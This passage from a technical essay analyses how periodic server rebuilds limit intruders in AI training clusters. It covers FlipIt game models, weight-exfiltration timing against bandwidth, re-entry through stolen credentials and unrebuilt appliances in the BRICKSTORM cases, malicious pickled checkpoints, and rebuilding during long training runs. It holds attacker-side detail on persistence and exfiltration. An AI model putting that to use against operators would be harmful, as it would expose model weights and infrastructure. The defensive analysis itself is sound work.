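At a mean interval of 30 days, the exponential schedule works better than the fixed one against an intruder who times the break-in and slightly worse against one who doesn't. At a mean of 7 days, it works worse against both, because the fixed schedule already stops them and a few of the random intervals run past 10 days, which lets some intruders through. An operator who can rebuild at intervals shorter than $w$ therefore has little reason to make the timing unpredictable. If the operator wants some unpredictability for other reasons, a hard upper limit on the interval preserves the protection. For example, intervals chosen at random between 4 and 9 days would never give the intruder 10 days.

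### An intruder who keeps coming back

The calculations so far cover a single break-in. In their 2013 paper *FlipIt*, Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels, Alina Oprea and Ronald Rivest analysed a game in which the intruder can return as often as they like. Two players compete for control of one resource, such as a server. Either can take control at any moment, and neither sees the other's moves as they happen. A player's score is the share of time they spend in control, minus a fixed penalty for each move they make.

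Suppose a break-in uses resources that the intruder values at $k_A$ days of control. If the defender rebuilds every $T$ days and the intruder doesn't know when, each break-in gives the intruder $T/2$ days of control on average, or less if the intruder breaks in again before the next rebuild. Breaking in is worthwhile only when $T/2$ is greater than $k_A$. If $k_A$ is 10, rebuilding more often than every 20 days makes each attempt a loss on average, so the intruder does best to give up. Van Dijk and colleagues concluded that moving fast can drive an opponent out of the game, provided each move uses few resources.

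The defender's costs matter too. If the intruder breaks in every $A$ days, and less often than the defender rebuilds, the intruder holds the server for a share $T/(2A)$ of the time. If each rebuild costs the defender as much as $k_D$ days of control are worth, the total loss is

$$L = \frac{T}{2A}+\frac{k_D}{T},$$

and it is smallest when

$$T=\sqrt{2Ak_D}.$$

If a break-in happens every 200 days and each rebuild is as bad for the defender as losing control of the server for one day, the best interval between rebuilds is 20 days. The intruder then holds the server 5% of the time. If both sides act at regular intervals and the intruder needs 10 days of control to justify each break-in, that share is only just enough, and neither side gains by changing its pace.

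Few operators know how often intruders break in to a particular server. Because the interval depends on the square root of $A$, an estimate of $A$ that is wrong by a factor of 100 changes the interval by only a factor of 10. Even so, that could mean rebuilding every month instead of every three days.

The best kind of schedule in FlipIt depends on what the intruder can learn. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that rebuilding at regular intervals from a random starting date works better against an intruder who learns nothing about the defender's moves than any schedule of independent random intervals with the same average rate. This is because uneven intervals make the average foothold last longer.

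The result reverses if the intruder learns when the last rebuild took place. A regular schedule then works very badly, because the intruder can break in straight after each rebuild and hold the server almost all the time. In the example, each break-in gives the intruder 20 days of control and costs only as much as 10 days are worth. With an exponential schedule, knowing when the last rebuild happened doesn't help the intruder time the next break-in. If the intruder returned every 20 days against random rebuilds with a mean of 20 days, they would hold the server about 63% of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues found that the defender can do better still by waiting a fixed time after each rebuild and then a random time, which avoids paying for two rebuilds in quick succession.

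The game leaves out two things that matter for AI servers. It values control by the day, so a player who loses the server on Tuesday can win back the same value on Wednesday. But once an intruder has finished copying the model weights, later rebuilds recover nothing. The game also assumes that every break-in takes the same effort, $k_A$. The first break-in may take weeks and the second a few seconds, if the rebuilt server still has the same flaw. When $k_A$ falls close to zero, no practical interval discourages the intruder. Fixing the flaw or revoking the stolen password raises $k_A$ again, which may do more for the defender than halving the interval.

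### Rebuilding every minute

Van Dijk and colleagues thought that virtual machines could make the defender's moves easy, because software can quickly replace one from a stored copy. Yih Huang, Arun Sood and their colleagues at George Mason University in Virginia had already been working on this for about a decade. They called their system self-cleansing intrusion tolerance, or SCIT. Like the NIST control, it is based on the assumption that some attacks will get through.

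SCIT keeps more virtual servers than it needs and rotates them through a cycle. A clean server goes online and answers requests. After a set time it enters a grace period, in which it finishes its current requests but accepts no new ones. A controller then takes it offline and restores it from a known-good image, and it waits as a clean spare until its next turn. Another server has meanwhile taken its place, so users shouldn't notice the change. The controller has to be isolated from the servers, or an intruder on one of them could stop the rotation.

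The researchers measured success by exposure time, the time a server spends online between cleanings, and reported exposure times of less than a minute. Exposure time is the $T$ used above, so a foothold on the server lasts less than half a minute on average.

How many machines this takes depends on how long each one is out of service. If a server works for a time $e$ and then spends a time $c$ being restored and waiting, the operator needs

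$$1+\frac{c}{e}$$

machines for each one in service. A virtual web server that works for one minute and is away for two needs three machines per place. The same cycle would be absurd for a physical AI server. Reinstalling one of NVIDIA's DGX machines takes 15 to 60 minutes, so keeping one in service for a minute at a time would take between 16 and 61 of them.

SCIT suits services that handle many short, independent requests, such as web pages or the lookups that turn internet names into addresses. The grace period must be at least as long as the longest request, so a 20-minute download would either keep the server exposed for 20 minutes or be cut off. As with other replaceable servers, lasting data such as a customer's order must be stored elsewhere. A training job is nearly the opposite of such a service, because it keeps its working state spread across the memory of many servers for weeks.

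### Whether attacks are too fast for rebuilding

Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, objected that attacks take milliseconds, so even a server replaced every minute gives an intruder far more time than they need. He is plainly right about some attacks. A prepared program can exploit a known flaw almost instantly. A secret key of four kilobytes takes about a third of a millisecond to send at 100 megabits per second, and changing one line in a training script takes little longer. No practical refresh interval is short enough to prevent this, so the remedy for a stolen key is to replace it.

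Ptacek's objection is much weaker when the intruder wants something large. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, copying them out takes

$$\frac{8\times10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{8}\ \text{bits per second}} = 80{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 22 hours. A weekly rebuild would probably not stop this. An intruder who arrived at a random time would finish 87% of the time, and one who arrived just after a rebuild would always finish. An hourly rebuild would interrupt the copying every time. The intruder would get at most 45 gigabytes, or 4.5% of the file, which is not enough to run the model.

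The result depends heavily on how fast an intruder can copy data out. The table gives the chance that an intruder who arrives at a random time finishes copying out one terabyte before the next rebuild.

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Weekly rebuild | Daily rebuild | Hourly rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 87% | 7% | 0% |
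| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 99% | 91% | 0% |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Over 99% | 99% | 78% |

Even hourly rebuilds would usually come too late at an outgoing speed of 10 gigabits per second, which is not fast for a data centre, but weekly rebuilds are enough at 10 megabits per second. Cutting outgoing speed tenfold therefore gives the same protection as rebuilding ten times as often, and it will often be cheaper for servers that don't need to send much data outside.

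The limit has to cover all the traffic leaving the data centre. If it applied to each server separately, an intruder on ten of them could send a tenth of the file from each and finish in a tenth of the time. Network equipment that the servers can't reconfigure has to enforce the limit, since an intruder who controls a server can remove any limit set on it. Compressing the weights, or storing them with fewer bits per parameter, shortens the copying time in proportion, so operators should calculate that time from the smallest version of the file that would still be worth stealing. An intruder who gets back in after each rebuild can resume the copy where it stopped. At 100 megabits per second and one rebuild an hour, 23 visits would be enough to copy the whole file.

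Some goals take longer than copying data. An intruder who breaks in during the first week of a six-week training run and wants the finished weights has to keep access for five more weeks, or find a way back in at the end. For this intruder, even a monthly rebuild interval is shorter than $w$. An intruder who will settle for the latest checkpoint needs only enough time to copy it.

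## How intruders move ahead of a rebuild or return after it

Intruders who lose a machine to a rebuild may get back in through the same unpatched flaw or with credentials they stole earlier. They may also control another machine that is not scheduled for rebuilding, or have altered a stored file that the rebuilt machine will load. Each route needs its own countermeasure, because more frequent rebuilds do little against someone who can return within minutes.

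### How much time a returning intruder gets

Suppose an operator rebuilds a host every $T$ days and the intruder takes $r$ days to get back in each time. After each rebuild the host stays clean for $r$ days, the re-entry delay, and the intruder then controls it for the remaining $T-r$. The share of time under the intruder's control is

$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{r}{T}\right).$$

The share of time the intruder holds the host is zero when the delay before they return, $r$, is at least as long as the time between rebuilds, $T$, because the next rebuild comes first. With a delay of 3 days, the intruder holds the host 90% of the time if rebuilds are 30 days apart, 57% if they are 7 days apart, and never if they are 2 days apart.

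That last result holds only if rebuilds follow a regular schedule. If they come at random times averaging $T$ days apart (the exponential schedule described earlier), the intruder holds the host for a share $e^{-r/T}$ of the time, the chance that the last rebuild was more than $r$ days ago. With rebuilds averaging 2 days apart, the intruder would still hold the host 22% of the time. The result also assumes that the intruder starts from nothing after each rebuild, but someone who prepares the next break-in while still inside has a shorter $r$.

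If an intruder takes $r$ days to return after a rebuild and then needs $w$ days of unbroken access to finish a task, the operator can prevent it by rebuilding more often than every $r+w$ days. For a 3-day delay and a 10-day task, that means more often than every 13 days. Work that the intruder can resume after a rebuild is harder to stop. Weekly rebuilds would leave four days of access a week, so the intruder would finish the same task 19 days after the first rebuild.

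An intruder who can return within an hour of each rebuild would control a weekly-rebuilt host 99.4% of the time. Rebuilding every two hours would cut that to 50%. Keeping the weekly schedule but delaying the intruder's return to three days after each rebuild would cut it to 57%.

### The same flaw

An intruder's quickest way back is usually a flaw that the known-good image still contains. Operators have to patch the image before rebuilding from it, and they may not have long. *vCenter Flaw Exploited Just Five Days After Disclosure* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which attackers exploited a critical flaw in vCenter, VMware's software for managing virtual machines, five days after the software's maker disclosed it. An operator who updated images once a month would have had about a one-in-six chance of including the patch by then.

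Sometimes no patch exists when a server is rebuilt. *Suspected Chinese espionage attackers abusing BeyondTrust IT support zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes a flaw in appliances that IT staff use to control computers remotely. A suspected Chinese group exploited it on 29 August, but the manufacturer, BeyondTrust, did not disclose it until 15 October. For those 47 days, rebuilding an appliance from the manufacturer's current software would have put the flaw back. Greig adds that this group typically attacks a few chosen targets while a flaw is secret, then goes after every unpatched machine once it is public. Mandiant advised customers to treat any vulnerable appliance reachable from the internet as potentially compromised until someone had reviewed it, even after patching it.

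While a flaw remains unpatched, an operator can still limit who can reach it. In *MTD CBITS*, Bardas, Sundaramurthy and colleagues describe a system they built that regularly replaces virtual servers and gives each new one different internal addresses, passwords and keys. Its firewall rules let each server contact only those it needs. An intruder can attack the replacement through the same flaw but has to adjust the attack, and repeated attempts are easier to notice. This probably helps most with internal servers, since a public web server has to stay easy to find.

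### Stolen credentials

An intruder with a valid password doesn't need to exploit a software flaw. Bardas and colleagues cite figures from Mandiant, whose testers are hired by companies to attack their networks. On average, the testers had administrator credentials for the whole network within three days of getting in.

Intruders can reach other servers within a day. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by CISA, NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, traces one break-in to a web server that intruders entered on 11 April 2024. The same day, they used a service account (an account meant for programs) to reach a domain controller, a server that checks logins for a network, and copied its database of accounts. On 12 April they did the same on a second domain controller, inside the internal network. They used an outside IT company's account from that second database to log in to vCenter and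 install the BRICKSTORM backdoor. Rebuilding the web server a week later would have removed their original way in, but they would still have had the copied account databases.

Besides giving the rebuilt host new keys, the operator should replace any credentials that users or programs stored on it. Asking every researcher for a new password each week would be impractical, so credentials that expire automatically are better. If a storage key lasts 90 days, an intruder who copies it on the first day can use it from another machine to read checkpoints until day 90, however often the operator rebuilds the host. A 12-hour token limits this access to 12 hours, if the intruder can't use it to obtain another.

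Intruders may still have access after a password is changed. CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* describes intruders who reached a victim's online documents with stolen session tokens, which let a user stay logged in without entering the password again. In at least one case, they also registered their own device as the second factor for a user's logins. Besides changing passwords, the operator has to end existing sessions and remove unknown devices.

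Some credentials come with the software. Google found BRICKSTORM on Dell appliances that help companies recover virtual machines, and traced the break-in to default credentials in the product. Reinstalling the same version would have restored those credentials, so customers needed a corrected version from Dell.

### Machines the schedule omits

The BRICKSTORM intruders succeeded on machines that security teams often don't monitor and ordinary rebuild schedules rarely include. Yoder and colleagues found the backdoor on Linux and BSD appliances from several manufacturers, but the group consistently targeted vCenter and the VMware hosts that vCenter manages.

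The average of 393 days undetected, mentioned earlier, looks credible but may be somewhat low. It covers only break-ins that somebody eventually found, and because the victims' logs had often expired, the intruders may have arrived before the earliest surviving evidence. Two separately reported cases lasted longer than the average. In the one that began with the web server, the intruders used BRICKSTORM until at least 3 September 2025, about 510 days after they entered. Volexity's case had lasted at least 18 months.

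The group usually did most of its work through one copy of BRICKSTORM and kept two or more other compromised appliances as backups, according to Yoder and colleagues. Rebuilding only the machine that showed suspicious activity would have left the backups in place. BRICKSTORM also monitors itself and reinstalls if something disrupts it, so deleting its file from a running machine may not remove it. A rebuild started from outside the machine avoids that problem because the malware isn't running.

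Control of vCenter matters more than control of any one server. In at least two cases, intruders used vCenter to clone virtual machines that held passwords or checked logins. They read the clones' disks without switching the clones on, so the security software installed there never ran. In one log that Google published, 28 minutes passed between the command to create a clone and the command to delete it. Rebuilding the original virtual machine every day would not have prevented the cloning. CISA, NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warn that intruders with this access can also create hidden virtual machines, which no rebuild schedule would list.

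The overlooked machine may belong to another company. In Volexity's case, the intruders returned after the first clean-up by logging in to the victim's firewall with stolen administrator credentials, then put malware on a storage appliance. The Hacker News reports that investigators later found BRICKSTORM on the firewall of the victim's IT provider, where it had been since around the original break-in. The investigators believe the intruders got in through the provider.

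The group, which Google now calls Armory Castle, remained active in late 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits BeyondTrust* (2026), published in October, describes how the intruders found a way to take every credential stored on a remote-support appliance and changed files that survive restarts and configuration resets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits vSphere* (2026), published in November, describes the next stage, in which they used a previously unknown flaw to get into vCenter. Jones's *Chinese espionage group targets critical flaw in VMware vCenter* (2026) confirms that the intruders got in through the remote-support appliances.

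An operator can find omitted machines by comparing the rebuild schedule with every address active on the network. Yoder and colleagues recommend looking for appliances that should have been switched off and products left over from sales trials, as well as the obvious firewalls and storage. They also suggest checking which appliances contact the internet from their management addresses. Appliances seldom have a good reason to do this except to fetch updates or send crash reports to the manufacturer. In an AI data centre, the machines to look for include the login servers, the storage controllers, and the servers that assign jobs to hosts. Machines that the operator can't rebuild often need tighter network limits and logs kept elsewhere.

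### Spread between hosts

An intruder who holds several hosts can use one to retake another. Epidemiologists have a standard model for infections that people can catch again after recovering, and it fits this situation fairly well. Let $h$ be the share of hosts that the intruder holds. Each held host breaks into another, picked at random, every $s$ days, and the attempt achieves nothing if the intruder already holds the target. The operator rebuilds each host at random times averaging $T$ days apart. Then

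$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\frac{h(1-h)}{s}-\frac{h}{T}.$$

The first term counts newly held hosts and the second counts rebuilt ones. They balance when

$$h=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{s}{T}\right),$$

which is the re-entry formula with $s$ in place of $r$. If $s$ is 5 days and $T$ is 30, the intruder ends up holding about 83% of the hosts. A foothold that lasts $T$ days on average produces $T/s$ others while the rest of the fleet is still clean, so the intruder dies out only if the average time between rebuilds falls below 5 days.

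A fixed schedule does better if the operator staggers the rebuilds and the intruder picks targets without knowing when each was last rebuilt. A new foothold then lasts $T/2$ days on average and produces $T/(2s)$ others, which raises the threshold from 5 days to 10. But an intruder who can tell which hosts are freshly rebuilt will choose those and keep each for nearly the full $T$ days, which brings the threshold back to 5 days.

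| Average time between rebuilds | One host, fixed schedule, intruder returns after 3 days | Fleet, random schedule, spread every 5 days | Fleet, fixed schedule, blind spread every 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 90% held | 83% held | 79% held |
| 14 days | 79% | 64% | 40% |
| 7 days | 57% | 29% | 0% |
| 4 days | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An intruder takes time to reach these levels. In a fleet of 1,000 hosts with random monthly rebuilds, an intruder who starts with one host would hold half the fleet after about six weeks. Removing an intruder can take even longer. If an intruder holds 100 hosts in a very large fleet and the average time between rebuilds is 4 days, the expected number of compromised hosts falls to one after about three months. If the average is 2.5 days, this takes about three weeks.

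One machine that nobody rebuilds can keep an intruder in the network indefinitely. If the intruder breaks into a new host every 5 days from each machine it holds, and the operator rebuilds the other machines every 4 days on average, the intruder will still hold about four of them at any time. Adding the omitted machine to the schedule would do more than rebuilding the others more often.

The rate of spread is the weakest part of the calculation. In the 2024 case, the intruders reached two domain controllers within about a day, which suggests that 5 days may be optimistic. But they had picked those servers for their value, and breaking into hundreds of ordinary hosts would attract more attention. The operator can also slow the spread by having hosts accept logins only from a few administrative machines. If each break-in then takes 20 days, the random-schedule threshold rises to 20 days. Hosts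 in a training job have to exchange data with one another but seldom need to log in to one another.

### Rebuilding every host at once

In a rolling rebuild, clean hosts run alongside ones that the intruder may still control. When the operator knows about an intruder, it is safer to cut off all affected machines, rebuild them together and replace the credentials before reconnecting anything. Incident responders call this a coordinated eviction.

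After intruders hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a program for monitoring networks, the US government published detailed guidance on evicting them. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* tells agencies to first work out which systems share trust or credentials with the affected servers. Agencies are to treat any credentials found on a compromised machine as at risk, and any system those accounts later accessed as compromised.

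The eviction follows a fixed order. The agency disconnects its network from the internet and resets the master account that Microsoft's login system uses to issue tickets. It does this twice because the system also accepts the previous password. Staff then remove the malware they know about, check the software on network devices against the manufacturers' hashes, and remove unknown second-factor devices. After that they rebuild the altered machines and replace passwords and keys across the network, including those for service accounts and network equipment. They restart every server and check that each step is complete before reconnecting, and they keep any unfinished machine off the network.

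Most credentials change after the rebuilds, because an intruder who still had a foothold on a machine could copy any new ones issued before then. The operators of an AI cluster would need to replace similar credentials, including the keys that sign its access tokens and certificates. Otherwise, an intruder who had copied those keys could issue themselves new credentials.

Rebuilding depends heavily on finding every compromised machine. If an intruder holds 100 machines and the operator has a 1% chance of overlooking each one, the chance of missing at least one is 63%. In the spread model, an intruder with a single machine can retake much of a fleet within weeks. Investigators need time to search, but the intruder may notice them, as the BRICKSTORM group did before it planted its dormant copy. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) advises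 agencies to phone the users of compromised machines instead of emailing them, and to keep malware samples off public analysis sites. According to NetSec.News' *CISA Issues Guidance on Malicious Network Activity Detection and Incident Response*, an intruder who realises they have been discovered may even set off ransomware.

A coordinated eviction is very disruptive, and CISA tells agencies to assess the effect on critical work before they start. An operator with thousands of AI servers may not be able to rebuild them all in one night. One compromise is to build a separate clean network and move each host there after its rebuild. The job can then take several days without exposing the clean hosts, as long as the old network can't reach the new one and the two share no credentials or writable storage.

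Scheduled rebuilds have a different purpose, since the operator doesn't know whether there is an intruder to remove, and staggering them can help. Bardas and colleagues calculated what happens when an attack has to pass through three servers that the operator replaces every 10 or 11 minutes. When all three cycles started together, 407 replacements a day interrupted the attack 262 times. Staggering the starting times raised this to 381 with the same number of replacements. Staggering works well against an attack in progress, but an established intruder can return to a rebuilt server from one that wasn't rebuilt at the same time. An operator can use staggered rebuilds routinely and reserve coordinated ones for known break-ins.

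### Files that a rebuilt AI host loads again

A rebuilt host can also let the intruder back in by loading a file the intruder altered on shared storage. AI clusters are particularly exposed because their hosts share so much storage.

Many clusters keep researchers' home directories on shared storage and attach them to every host, so that people find the same files wherever their jobs run. These directories often hold login keys, software packages, and settings files that run commands at login. If an intruder has altered a user's directory, a rebuilt host may run the intruder's code as soon as that user logs in or starts a job. On a busy cluster, the re-entry delay could be only minutes.

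Administrators' accounts should not use shared home directories, because anything that runs from them would have an administrator's powers. For other users, the operator can run jobs in containers that can access only the folders they need and that take software packages from the image. Blocking programs from running directly from shared storage is only a partial defense, because an approved program such as Python can still read and run a script stored there.

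Job scripts carry a similar risk. A training job usually starts from a script that sets its options and launches the program on each host. The scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to hosts) may run this script again automatically after an interruption. Some schedulers also run preparation scripts with full privileges before each job. If these scripts are on storage that ordinary users can write to, an intruder can alter them and regain control of every host that runs them. The operator should keep approved scripts in a code repository that requires a second person's review, and have each host fetch a specific version and check its hash.

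Some checkpoints can run code, even though they look like plain data. Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, stores instructions for recreating them, which can include function calls. Anyone who can alter a pickled checkpoint can make the host run commands when it loads the file. Python's documentation warns users never to load pickled data they don't trust. PyTorch, a widely used library for training AI models, has long used pickle to save checkpoints.

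Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default loads only an approved set of object types. This is a large improvement, but the file format can still contain instructions, and the filter meant to block them can have mistakes. Earlier versions had a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) that let a malicious file run code even with the restriction turned on. Developers also sometimes turn the restriction off because an old checkpoint contains an object that isn't on the approved list.

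Safetensors, a file format from the AI company Hugging Face, stores data without instructions to execute. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of the header, which is plain text listing each block of numbers with its name, type, shape and position. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. Loading the file doesn't call any functions named in it. A bug in the loading software could still let a file run code, but the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the software in 2023 and found no such flaw.

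A checkpoint for resuming training holds the model's weights, the optimiser's running averages, the position in the dataset and the state of the random-number generator. Developers can store all of these as blocks of numbers and plain text, but many programs still pickle some of them. For example, PyTorch's format for checkpoints split across many files has used a pickled index. The loading program should refuse pickled files, because if it silently falls back to them, an intruder could replace the safe file with an unsafe one. An operator can convert old checkpoints on a machine with no credentials or outside connection, then wipe the machine.

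Someone can change the numbers in a checkpoint even if it is stored in a safe format. To detect this, the host that writes the checkpoint can hash each file and send the hashes to a separate system, which signs them and does not allow later edits. A rebuilt host then checks the files against the signed hashes before loading them. A full checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model may take about 14 terabytes. One host hashing two gigabytes per second would need almost two hours to check it, but 100 such hosts splitting the work could finish in about 70 seconds.

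These hashes catch changes that an intruder makes after the checkpoint is saved. If the intruder controlled the host that wrote the checkpoint, the altered numbers will have a valid signature. An operator who discovers the break-in then needs a checkpoint saved before the intruder arrived and kept on storage that the training hosts can't overwrite. If the intruder stayed as long as those in the BRICKSTORM cases, that checkpoint might have to be more than a year old.

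## Rebuilding during a training run that lasts weeks

The schedules described so far depend on taking one host out of service while the others keep working. Large training runs usually don't allow this, because thousands of hosts work in step on the same calculation. When one drops out, the rest have to stop until the operator replaces it. AI companies still take hosts out of training clusters every day, mostly because the hosts break, and a rebuild schedule can make use of these removals.

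### Why losing one host stops the job

A training job repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the accelerators divide up a batch of data, process it and calculate how the model's weights should change. They then combine their results so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports steps of about 20 seconds in very large jobs at Meta. (LLMs are large language models, and GPUs are the graphics chips that most clusters use as accelerators.) No accelerator can begin the next step until it has the others' results, so one missing host holds up all of them.

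After a failure, the job normally shuts down on every host and restarts from the last checkpoint. In *TrainMover*, Lao, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured an average of 6.47 minutes for this process in jobs on 8,192 GPUs. Stopping and cleaning up took half a minute, and finding and preparing a replacement took another minute and a half. The remaining 4.45 minutes were spent loading the checkpoint, reopening the connections between hosts, and warming up, which includes compiling code and reserving memory. Larger jobs take longer to restart: Salpekar and colleagues found that opening the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000, and that a full restart with 98,000 took up to 10 minutes.

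Before a planned stop, the operator can save a checkpoint, so the job loses only the time it takes to save and restart. After an unplanned stop, the job must also repeat every step since the last checkpoint. *AXLearn* (2025) describes a hardware failure in a job on 32,768 TPUs, Google's own accelerators. The software swapped in replacements within 4 minutes, but the job lost 21 minutes in all, including the repeated work.

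Saving more often leaves less to repeat, but each save takes time too. *SPARe* (2026) gives a formula for the interval between checkpoints that keeps a job running for the largest share of the time:

$$T_c = T_s+\sqrt{T_s^2+2T_s(T_f+T_r)}.$$

Here $T_s$ is the time a save takes, $T_f$ the average time between failures and $T_r$ the restart time. With a one-minute save, a failure every 3.1 hours and a 10-minute restart, the best interval between saves is about 21 minutes, so a failure destroys about 10 minutes of work on average. If a save takes only 6 seconds, the best interval falls to about 6 minutes and the average loss to about 3 minutes.

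Some newer systems save almost continuously. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, copies the training state into the memory of other hosts after every step, which slows training by less than 0.9%, according to Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. Other systems can still lose time repeating steps. *Leto* (2026) describes a 64-GPU test, with checkpoints in memory and a spare host already partly prepared, in which recovery took 88 seconds, including 53 spent repeating lost steps. Rebuilds are planned, so an operator can avoid this loss by starting each one straight after a save.

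### Maintenance trains

Meta already takes servers out of its training clusters in rotation to update them, a method that *Maintaining large-scale AI capacity at Meta* (2024) calls maintenance trains. One small group at a time leaves service, receives all its pending updates and returns, while the other groups stay in service. Meta guarantees that the train reaches every server within a certain time but doesn't say how long that is, and slow updates may take several cycles.

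At the time, Meta had more than 30 kinds of maintenance operation and 50 components to keep updated. A program called OpsPlanner takes the servers out of service, keeps overlapping operations from conflicting, and checks that each server has the right updates before it returns. It also protects the spare capacity Meta sets aside for maintenance and for failures. If either reserve runs out, the trains stop automatically.

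Because the train moves gradually, servers in the same cluster run different versions of some software for a while. Meta accepts this for low-level components, which can take hours to install or require a restart. The job's own software, including the library it uses to access the GPUs, stays the same on every server because different versions within one job would make faults very hard to trace. A rolling rebuild could likewise change the host's image during a cycle but keep the job's container at the same version for the whole run.

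Meta had to decide how many servers each group should contain. Large groups mean fewer interruptions, but the company has to keep more capacity in reserve to cover for them. Suppose a cycle lasts $T$, the operator divides the cluster into $k$ groups, and each change of group stops the job for a time $r$. The job loses a share $kr/T$ of its time, and the operator needs spares equal to $1/k$ of the cluster. The total,

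$$C=\frac{kr}{T}+\frac{1}{k},$$

is smallest when $k=\sqrt{T/r}$. For a 14-day cycle and a 10-minute restart, that gives about 45 groups. In a cluster of 2,048 hosts, each group would have about 46. The job would lose 2.2% of its time, and the spares would add another 2.2% to the size of the cluster.

Meta's maintenance trains probably remove few footholds. Meta defines maintenance as updating or verifying software and firmware, and it doesn't describe wiping servers. An update replaces only the components that have a new version, so an added login key or scheduled task could survive every update. But the trains already do the difficult part of a rolling rebuild, which is safely taking servers out of a busy cluster and returning them. An operator with a similar system could also wipe each server while it is out of the cluster.

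Meta also lets some AI services avoid maintenance trains where possible. A rebuild schedule with the same exemption would need to limit how long a job can postpone the rebuilding of its servers. Otherwise, a long run could delay every rebuild until it finished.

### How often training stops anyway

The best-known figures on how often long training runs stop come from Meta's training of a 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 GPUs, or 2,048 hosts with eight GPUs each. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job stopped 466 times during 54 days of the run. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for firmware upgrades and changes to settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

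Despite this, the job spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and it needed significant manual intervention only three times. Meta also upgraded firmware and the Linux kernel on its hosts during the run. Developers can therefore change the hosts during a long training run without ruining it, at least when they have tested the changes.

Reliability has improved since the Llama 3 run, which had 3.8 unexpected interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a later job on about 32,000 GPUs, which spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. At 100,000 GPUs, however, they expect a failure every 18 minutes, or about 6.4 a day per 1,000 servers, so failures would rise much faster than the number of machines. If every failure stopped the whole job for 10 minutes, only 44% of the time would remain for training.

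Developers keep spare hosts so that they can restart quickly. Meta says it built two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs each and trained the largest Llama 3 model on one of them. Roughly a third of that cluster was outside the job, though most of that third was presumably doing other work. Lao and colleagues report that Alibaba keeps 6% of its GPUs as backups. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 60 hosts with four in reserve. The team needed the spares almost every week.

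ByteDance manages with much less spare capacity. Wan and colleagues set the number of spares to be enough in 99% of cases, which came to four for a job on 1,024 machines. Software installs an image on each spare, tests the machine and puts it into a low-power sleep until the job needs it. One ByteDance job ran for three months on 9,600 GPUs and spent up to 97% of its time on useful training. ByteDance's spares are close to what a rebuild schedule needs, because each receives its image and passes its tests before it joins the job.

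### Jobs that keep running during a swap

Some newer systems don't stop the whole job when a host fails. Salpekar and colleagues divided about 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. The failed host's group leaves, and the other 11 continue. When the group returns, it copies the current state from a healthy group and contributes nothing to its first step. It still receives the combined result of that step, so its state then matches that of the other groups.

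In a full-scale test, losing and recovering one group stalled the job for about 3 minutes in total. The researchers calculate that recovering this way would raise the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. They could run only one short test at that size, so they checked the effect on model quality with smaller models on 256 GPUs and found no meaningful difference.

An operator could use the same method for rebuilds. Rebuilding one group of 1,024 hosts a day would cover the cluster in 12 days. If each rebuild took two hours, the job would run at eleven-twelfths of its speed for those two hours and stall for about 3 minutes, losing about 0.9% of that day's output.

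Google's training systems can also run on fewer machines for a while. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a report on a family of Google models, describes a run in which hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. Each failure delayed the job by tens of seconds, while waiting for replacement machines would have taken 10 minutes or more. The job then continued at about 97% of full speed.

Spare hardware can also make it easier to rebuild servers during a run. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine with 2,304 hosts in 144 blocks of 16, where optical switches can connect any of the blocks. When the machine runs four jobs of a common size, 16 blocks are left as spares. Without the switches, each host would have to be available more than 99.9% of the time for large jobs to run well, and a two-hour rebuild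 every 14 days would alone reduce availability to 99.4%. By swapping in a spare for each block in turn, an operator could rebuild all 144 in 12 days, at two hours per block.

Instead, Lao and colleagues' system keeps the full number of hosts in the job. A replacement host prepares in the background during training. It runs a practice training step using recorded messages from other hosts, which triggers most of the slow setup, and does much of the work of joining the network. The job then pauses while the new host copies the training state from the host it replaces. In tests with up to 1,024 GPUs, the pause lasted less than 20 seconds. When the researchers replaced hosts every 10 minutes, the job spent 97% of its time training, compared with 42% when each replacement required a full restart.

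Copying the state directly from the departing host is risky if an intruder may control that host, because the replacement would receive any numbers the intruder had changed. If another group holds the same state, the operator can copy it from there or compare the two copies.

### Four schedules for 2,048 hosts

Suppose that a cluster has as many hosts as the Llama 3 job used, that rebuilding and testing a host takes two hours, and that an ordinary restart of the job takes 10 minutes.

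The simplest schedule is to rebuild every host just before the run and rebuild none during it. This takes no time from training, and the operator can check the whole cluster before anything valuable is on it. But a foothold that an intruder plants on the first day of a 54-day run may last until the end. An intruder who wants the finished weights can wait for them, and one who arrives at a random time and needs 10 days has an 81% chance of finishing before the run ends.

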